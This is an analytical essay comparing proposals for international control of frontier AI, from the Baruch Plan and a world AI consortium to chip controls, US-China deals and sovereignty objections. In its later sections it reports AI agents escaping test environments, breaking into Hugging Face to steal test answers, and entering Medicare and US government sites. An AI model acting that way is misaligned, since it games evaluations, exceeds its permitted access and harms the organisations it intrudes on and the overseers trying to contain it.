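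The commission in the Soviet plan of 1947 would also have had laboratories for research on peaceful uses, to keep its staff skilled and up to date. Both sides therefore thought that inspectors needed to do some science themselves, and the Soviet plan would have let them do it without giving the commission a monopoly. A stop-only regulator for AI could similarly experiment on small models, but its own rules would keep it from experimenting on frontier models.

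The majority rejected the Soviet plan in April 1948 by nine votes to two. Their reasons, which Goldschmidt helped write, were that the plan had no effective way to find secret plants and no prompt enforcement, and that the Soviet Union still insisted that the ban take effect before any inspections were agreed. In May the commission reported a deadlock after more than 200 meetings. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

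### Why the plan failed

Each explanation of the failure implies something different for AI.

Goldschmidt mainly emphasizes distrust and the order of the steps. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the Soviet Union opened its territory. It had about half a dozen in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948. The Soviet Union relied on keeping its factories' locations secret to protect them from those bombs, and wanted the bombs gone first. If this was the main obstacle, negotiators on AI should look for steps that both sides can take at the same time, each small enough that neither is exposed if the other cheats.

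Another explanation for the plan's failure is the veto. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, sets the Soviet refusal to give up its veto beside the American refusal to give up the bomb without adequate controls. That would suggest leaving punishment of great powers out of an AI treaty, though dropping Baruch's clause on punishment would probably not have saved his plan. In March 1947, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko argued that an authority with unlimited control could interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs. In June he called international ownership itself "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* also blames reluctance to give up sovereignty, and argues that AI agreements should make giving it up politically easier.

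The official Soviet explanation was that the Authority would have put Soviet atomic production under American control and let the United States collect military intelligence. This was self-serving but had some basis, since ten of the commission's twelve members, including the United States, leaned towards the American position. A country that expects its rivals to win most votes has reason to think that they would control whatever is jointly owned.

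It is also possible that no plan would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. The first Soviet reactor started up six days before the December vote.

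Goldschmidt came to wonder whether he had helped defeat a useful compromise. By February 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They renounced such weapons with no assurance that everyone else would, a step he and his colleagues had dismissed as unrealistic. Most of these countries accepted periodic inspection by the IAEA, founded in 1957. He didn't believe either superpower would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but thought talks on the Soviet plan might have led to an early limit on their arsenals. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

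Zaidi and Dafoe's account fits the evidence best. Both governments worked on bombs throughout the talks, and neither offered the first concession the other needed. The Authority was never created, so the episode is weak evidence about whether such a body could do its job. It is better evidence that a great power won't hand a decisive technology to an organisation it expects a rival to dominate.

### One world project for AI

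The closest AI equivalent of the Authority is the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would train frontier AI while everyone else stopped. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that testing a model after training is too late, because it might become dangerous during training. They say someone has to monitor the whole process and be ready to abort it, which they think is possible only if all such work happens in one place.

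To hold everyone else below the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also track AI chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrower AI systems below the threshold could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. But many published models already exceed it, so a consortium founded now could not begin with a monopoly at that level.

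MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs they could understand and prove safe. They would build more capable ones only after that, and would stop and wait if they couldn't prove those safe. Members would share the results, starting with scientific tools and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers wouldn't have to race anyone.

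Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A single central project might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. Recruiting from every member country would make secrets harder to keep. Some safety research could itself be dangerous, because a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model might also make the largest models much stronger. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium and what laws would enforce it.

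They also mention a "compute bank", a central pool of chips that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored their work. This would be a more limited kind of joint ownership, since an international organisation could own the computing power and let others design the models. It could stop a training run by switching off the job on its own machines, a practical power that a stop-only regulator lacks. But it would have that power only if most of the world's AI chips were in the pool, and host states and companies would have to give them up first.

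Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager have applied the argument about inspection to AI. They say an international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system in which many countries keep developing the technology. When dozens of projects are lawful, inspectors have to look inside each one to judge what it is building. If there is only one, they mainly have to find out whether anyone else is running a very large training job, which they might learn from chip sales and electricity use. A monopoly does have this advantage over licensed competition, but not over a complete ban, which would need no more monitoring because outsiders would face the same prohibition.

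AI would be harder to bring under one owner than atomic energy would have been in 1946. The consultants could build their plan around uranium, which had few commercial uses, and there was hardly any atomic industry to take over. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that it is already a major economic technology, and that the nuclear supply chain seems easier to control without disrupting industry. A world AI project would have to close or absorb businesses that already have customers.

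### One more competitor

Other plans for joint ownership would not stop anyone else from building frontier AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", build frontier AI together so that they don't depend on the United States and China. The co-authors include several researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

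Their case starts from cost. They project that the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had about 79,000 between them. None of the six could easily keep up alone, but they might together, with the help of five planned European "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 AI chips each. Talent is less of a problem, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

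Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries that buy American or Chinese AI risk losing access or having their data taken, while countries that refuse it risk falling behind. They say a joint project would give these countries a secure supply of AI and more influence over international rules. They cite CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the closer one because it gave Europe a competitor to Boeing without stopping Boeing from building aircraft.

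The blueprint would spread power more widely, which partly addresses the worry about a few companies and two countries controlling AI. It would not slow the race and might speed it up by adding a third well-funded developer trying to reach the frontier. Its builders would also need rules imposed from outside, like any other developer. People who support joint ownership because they fear superintelligence need a plan like MAGIC instead.

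### Who would control the project?

The main objection to a single world project is that everyone would fight to control the only frontier AI. Governments would compete over the project's leadership, its staff and access to its systems. The security measures that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, such as an isolated network, background checks and researchers who work in separate groups, protect mainly against theft and leaks. The same measures would also protect a faction that took over the management.

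The 1946 proposal by Barnard and colleagues to spread atomic plants around the world works badly as a model for AI. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant might still need a year to make a bomb, which would give others time to respond. Someone who copied the weights of a finished AI model could run it at once on suitable chips. MAGIC would keep its work at one site, or at fewer than ten, so seizing a single site might be enough to get the technology. Giving each major member its own copy would restore the balance but end the monopoly, because several governments would then hold the technology.

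Such a balance might not last either. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping. Each owner would therefore have a reason to try to get ahead of the others.

Supporters of joint ownership reply that somebody will own the most powerful AI anyway, and that several governments watching one another are safer owners than a single company or state. *Taking control* presents MAGIC as democratic oversight, in which world leaders and experts would decide when it was safe to go further. Staff from many countries could raise the alarm if one member tried to take over, and no commercial rival would hurry them.

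This reply is good if the alternative is the present race, but less persuasive if the alternative is a halt. MAGIC works only if its members can stop everyone else from training large models, and members with that ability could also decide that nobody should train them. Joint ownership would still have two advantages over a halt. It could reward countries for joining, and it would provide a secure place to do the research that might one day make further development safe.

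The owners would also need a way to make decisions. If every great power had a veto, any one of them could block a shutdown. If a majority ruled, a great power that lost a vote might build its own system outside the project. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb when ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan.

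## The case for agreements among powers without a central regulator

People who favor agreements without a central regulator expect any world body for AI to do no better than the Baruch Plan. They think limits will come from the few governments and companies able to build frontier AI, because only they can decide not to build it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doesn't think a coordinated slowdown has to start globally. Ball wrote in July 2026 that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

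Supporters of this approach disagree about what would make the parties keep to their limits. Some propose a deal between two governments, others control over the chip supply, a network of national testing institutes, or the threat of sabotage.

### A deal between the United States and China

In a two-country deal, each government would slow its own companies as long as the other did the same. Neither would need orders from an international body, because each already has power over the companies on its territory. If one cheated, the other would stop holding its companies back. That threat is believable because a government that was falling behind would want to catch up anyway. But it deters cheating only if the other government finds out early enough to catch up, and if both would rather slow down together than race.

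Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for an ambitious version in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to keep China from winning. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so slowing down alone would not give the United States enough time.

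The Washington think tank IFP proposes a milder approach to AI systems that do AI research. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what threshold. They would then give companies that crossed the threshold incentives to move chips and staff into applying existing AI or making further research safer. IFP wants American officials to work out joint guidelines with China and prepare ways to verify them.

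It also recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. But the controls may make a deal harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept limits that preserve that lead unless Washington offers to ease the controls in return.

So far the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's own name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds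 Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel might keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### Chips as leverage

A group of allies could also impose limits by controlling who gets advanced chips. Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, which would give countries an incentive to join.

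The plan relies on the small number of companies that make these chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Members would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and list it in a registry. They would then track chips from owner to owner, with random audits, and later build controls into the hardware.

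Belfield's certifying agency is a central body of a kind, but the chip exporters would do the enforcing. The plan's leverage also depends on compute continuing to drive progress. He thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts of power, which would require a very large supply of chips. He concedes that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made that scale unnecessary.

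"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, and keep chips from countries that might undercut the rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and defend one another, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit countries less like its members if they met its standards, and ideally would come to include the whole world. If some countries never joined, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

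Limiting AI and outcompeting China can be conflicting aims. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders agree, export controls give them a strong reason to build their own chip industry as fast as possible. The coalition would then have to stay ahead, which is a reason not to slow down. Control over chips would work best on countries that want to buy AI rather than lead in it. Such control could bring China under limits only if China believed it could join on acceptable terms.

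### A network of national testers

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) would focus on national institutes that test AI models. He was responding to a call by Finland and Norway, which the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed in September 2026. The leaders wanted to make testing mandatory before release and to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene governments when AI crossed a capability threshold. Komaitis considers the testing essential but is more cautious about the institution.

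His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate number resources, and ICANN manages other identifiers. Internet security developed similarly. A coordination centre opened after the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, but it did not become a world authority. Separate response teams appeared in many countries and industries, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them.

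For AI, Komaitis wants institutes that can reproduce one another's results, so that a test in London means the same as a test in Nairobi. The institutes would need common standards, accreditation and controlled access to companies' models. He also thinks a researcher in Nairobi might notice problems with language or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

With such a network, governments would rely less on companies for evidence about the companies' own products. But the network would not stop anything by itself. Internet security teams can cooperate easily because almost all of them want to fix a flaw once someone finds it, but a government that learns its leading company has built a dangerous model may want to keep it. Scholefield and colleagues rely on a similar network but add a treaty that obliges governments to pause any model the institutes reject. Komaitis himself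 notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and a few companies could make the network ineffective by refusing access.

### The threat of sabotage

Deterrence wouldn't need an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that the major powers were already entering a situation it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival getting close to dominant AI would try to stop the project. It might begin by spying, then disrupt training with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every power expects this, none should try for dominance. The paper recommended that governments make the threats clearer and build data centres away from cities.

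The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a threat of sabotage depends more on timing. A country with hidden nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to know when its enemy will strike. Sabotage has to come before the rival project succeeds, so a country threatening it needs to know how far the project has got. Sabotage may also only delay the project, particularly if the developer keeps copies of the weights elsewhere.

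The powers would also need a shared understanding of which AI activities would provoke an attack. Several leading companies openly aim to automate AI research, and a nervous rival could already treat that as a bid for dominance. MIRI's draft treaty keeps the threat of force but ties it to published compute limits, so governments would know what might provoke an attack. Deterrence is quicker to set up than any treaty, but it would probably be safer with one.

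### What AI developers propose

Some of the proposals AI companies made in 2026 included a central body. At that year's AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, OpenAI backed a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

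In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards and impartially analyse AI's capabilities and dangers. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. This resembles the plans for chips, except that the reward is finished AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that Altman did not specify how the rules would be enforced. It was also unclear whether China would belong. The business news site PYMNTS described a coalition without China as "a kind of NATO for AI".

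On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

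The employees wanted companies and countries to have the option of slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. The signatories included many senior researchers, so the letter is better evidence of what those researchers think than of opinion across the companies. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the wording as too soft, because it could make a threat to human survival look like something ordinary security measures could handle.

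In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reported that Anthropic had started on one part of his plan on its own, but that the rest required other companies and governments, including authoritarian ones.

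Later that month, at a UN meeting, Amodei proposed three areas for international cooperation, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems that let governments assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents

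Governments could begin all of this without a body that can order a halt, but someone would have to run the verification. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei published principles for legislation in November, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still thought pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

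Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", perhaps using a measure called perplexity. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considered the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but in a deal among companies, those that want to build more would decide when to raise a limit.

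Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July letter. A deal among the companies would therefore probably need government approval, even if no international body took part.

### The developers' commercial interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, as would safety rules too expensive for smaller firms to follow. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

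But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal, even though a slowdown might leave their companies behind his. Karpf also agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely.

Governments need to hear from developers because some of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself, but OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests days later. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests accepting the companies' offer to help write standards, on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the results are enforceable. This would let governments use what developers know without leaving the decisions to the companies.

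### Countries without a say

An agreement among the leading powers would leave most of the world exposed to the risks of frontier AI with no say in how much risk to accept. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned at the UN meeting of an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including one between a few countries and everyone else. He would reduce it with more open-source AI, which would spread the technology but make limits much harder to enforce.

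Leaving countries out also creates practical problems. A government that thinks the rules exist to protect the leaders' position has a reason to host projects that the members forbid. It might also join other middle-sized economies in building a competitor, as Abecassis and colleagues propose. A universal body would let these countries see the evidence and object in public, which they could not do from outside a private bargain, though it would not give them control over the United States or China.

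### Intelligence services in place of inspectors

Without a neutral inspector, each side would have to rely largely on its own spies and satellites. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without those countries' cooperation.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without a central regulator. Under their 1972 arms agreements, each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Missile silos were large, fixed and easy to count from orbit. Large data centres can also be found from orbit, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

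Intelligence is also hard to use in public. An agency that shows its evidence may reveal how it got it, but if it withholds the evidence, the accused government can deny everything and other countries have only a rival's word. A government that wants to speed up its own programme might also exaggerate what its rival is doing. MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres, which is a better answer. The two countries would still need agreed procedures for access and disputes, so their bilateral deal would begin to need some of the functions of a regulator.

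### Starting small and widening later

Supporters reply that a small group can agree sooner and admit others afterwards. Ball expects that a commitment by the United States and China would sway many other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this some support, since most of the world eventually joined after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967. But the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, so it remained unequal even as more countries joined.

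Small groups aren't always fast, either. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had only twelve members but still deadlocked because the two most important ones disagreed. The United States and China could do more than any other pair to slow AI development, but they may find it hardest to agree. A coalition of democracies would be easier to form but would leave out China, whose cooperation it most needs. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the allies have built and expanded a joint AI project. By then, China's chip industry might not need anything the coalition could offer.

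## The case against any international power to stop AI

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and its government rejects any international control over AI on grounds of national sovereignty. Other critics argue that a worldwide power to halt computing would lead to tyranny, that it is too early to write rules for superintelligence, or that controls modelled on nuclear ones would cost too much because AI has so many ordinary uses. Several of these critics support other kinds of rules.

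### National sovereignty

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position at the UN in September 2025: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). The United States told the UN's disarmament committee that year that attempts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

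Kratsios gave fuller reasons the following February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance should serve the needs of particular people and therefore "must be local", and that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would spoil the benefits of AI. He preferred adapting existing rules to particular uses and industries, because companies could predict what those rules would require.

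The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Kratsios as defining "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. He advised other countries to build on American AI and keep their sensitive data at home, rather than try to make everything themselves. This would still leave them dependent on American suppliers. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American export policy aims for the world to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. CSIS also reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that holds this view has little reason to let an international body halt its companies' work.

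The policy changed somewhat at home on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

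The United States did not change its position abroad. In July it sent a working-level official to the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). That same week the heads of American AI companies went to the UN and asked it to set controls (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). Even after agreeing to a channel with China for AI incidents, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

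The usual reply is that national control can't contain a risk that crosses borders. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. This supports cooperation more than it supports a powerful central body.

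In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Australia had no authority over the company testing the agent. If sovereignty entitles the United States to refuse a UN regulator, it also entitles Australia to object when an American system enters its health service. Some designs for an international body would also leave much of the control with national governments. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, national regulators would issue the licences and police the companies, which meets much of Kratsios's demand for local rules.

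A country can refuse to join a treaty for bad reasons as well as good ones. But as long as Washington refuses, the rules can't reach most frontier developers, however well someone answers its arguments. China, by contrast, does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though that falls short of accepting an order to stop.

### Surveillance and tyranny

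Enforcing a worldwide ban on some kinds of computing requires knowing what computers everywhere are doing. The investor Peter Thiel raised this objection in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He described the standard remedy for AI risk as a world government that would control all computers and log every keystroke, and he wondered whether that would be worse than the risk itself.

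The economist Bryan Caplan had argued more generally in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a tyranny covering the whole world might last much longer than earlier ones. Oppressive states have usually had freer neighbours, which gave their citizens somewhere to flee and something to compare their own lives with, and gave their rulers rivals to keep up with. A world tyranny would face none of these pressures. On this view, even a small chance that a world regulator turns into a world government is a serious reason not to create one.

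Current proposals are much less intrusive than logging keystrokes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of data centres but let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, far more computing power than a household has. The power to stop AI is also narrower than the power to govern. A regulator with only that power could not raise an army or run a country, and it would have no frontier AI to search everyone's messages.

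Leaving AI unregulated could also end in tyranny, because a company or government that controlled a superintelligence might be able to rule without anyone's consent. People who care about liberty therefore have to weigh that risk against the risk of a powerful regulator. The regulator looks like the smaller risk if superintelligence is near and its owner could control it, but if superintelligence is distant or impossible, the world would accept the surveillance for nothing.

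The objection gets stronger the longer a halt lasts. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed about tenfold every two years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 four years from now, and 16 H100s could train it in about two weeks. Two years after that, a single H100 could train it in a little over three weeks, so inspectors who began by visiting a few hundred large buildings would have to look for individual chips.

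Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, but the authorities would then have to monitor scientists as well as machines. Checks on the body's own conduct could limit abuse, but they would not make a dangerous training run easier to detect from outside. The objection applies to a ban meant to last for decades, but mostly not to a short pause that covers only the largest data centres.

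### Regulating jets before anyone had built one

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that it was too early to regulate superhuman AI. He compared it to regulating jet aircraft in the 1920s, before the jet engine existed. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable by building and improving engines. LeCun thought AI was at a similar stage, with no design yet for a system that could learn as well as a cat, so any rules would be guesses. He also thought that regulating research would help the largest companies keep out competitors.

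Governments already had international rules for aircraft in the 1920s. The Paris Convention of 1919 required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness, twenty years before the first jet flew. It was written without knowledge of jet engines, but it set up a system that later regulators could extend to new aircraft. The history of aviation therefore supports LeCun much better on detailed technical rules than on whether to have a regulator.

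Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase in a year. By late 2026 agents had also begun to cause trouble outside the laboratory. Besides the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

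Some developers now act as though the danger is real. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) describes once-hypothetical risks as "now concrete" and calls for legally binding government tests of the most advanced models before release. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, so LeCun's worry about competition still applies.

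His comparison no longer works as an argument against all rules, because these systems exist and have entered government websites without permission. It has more force against detailed rules for superintelligence, which nobody has built, so nobody can say with confidence which safeguards would hold. The incidents of 2026 were failures of containment and monitoring during tests, so they make a strong case for secure test environments and prompt reporting, but a weaker one for stopping frontier AI everywhere.

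The UN panel warned that if we wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it. When a jet engine failed, it destroyed at most one aircraft, and engineers could redesign the engine afterwards. Developers will probably be able to learn from most AI failures in the same way. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no second attempt, so the objection depends on whether smaller failures would give developers enough warning first.

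### The trouble with the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" on the grounds that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways that matter for control.

AI has far more uses than nuclear power, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Businesses and governments can use AI in almost any kind of work, so strict controls on it would disrupt much more ordinary activity. The essay accepts that AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but points out that having more physics PhDs might too, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

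AI also lacks an ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a finished model is easy to copy. In this view, export controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it.

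Finally, atomic bombs and AI differ in military value. Even an old, crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, so there is a clear line between having one and not. AI becomes more useful by degrees, as engines and electricity did, so there is no obvious place to set a treaty limit.

The disagreement over chips is partly about timing. By Belfield's count of manufacturers, chips are currently easier to control than nuclear equipment. A treaty could rely on chip controls until China catches up, but it would have to start soon, and those controls alone couldn't sustain a halt of several decades.

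The losses depend on what a regulator stops. A limit on new frontier training runs would let hospitals and businesses keep using the models they have, but they would lose the improvements that better models might have brought, including new medicines, and that loss would grow every year. The essay concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting military advantage, which would bring AI closer to the nuclear case, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of a halt mostly care about that possibility, so the two sides disagree here about what AI will become.

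The essay doesn't oppose international rules. It favors improving existing institutions, and its models include ICAO, the Law of the Sea treaty and the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the American market without owning a drug company. Someone could accept the whole argument against copying the IAEA and still want a regulator with the power to stop AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take a middle position. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and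 recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

Resilience has a practical advantage over a halt because it doesn't require any foreign government's agreement. Secure software makes a hospital safer whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a copy from the internet. Resilience helps much less against an AI system that outmanoeuvres every defender. The two approaches are compatible, and Microsoft recommends both mandatory testing and investment in resilience.

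### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the year's safety failures. The text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) asks each company for four layers of control:

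- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

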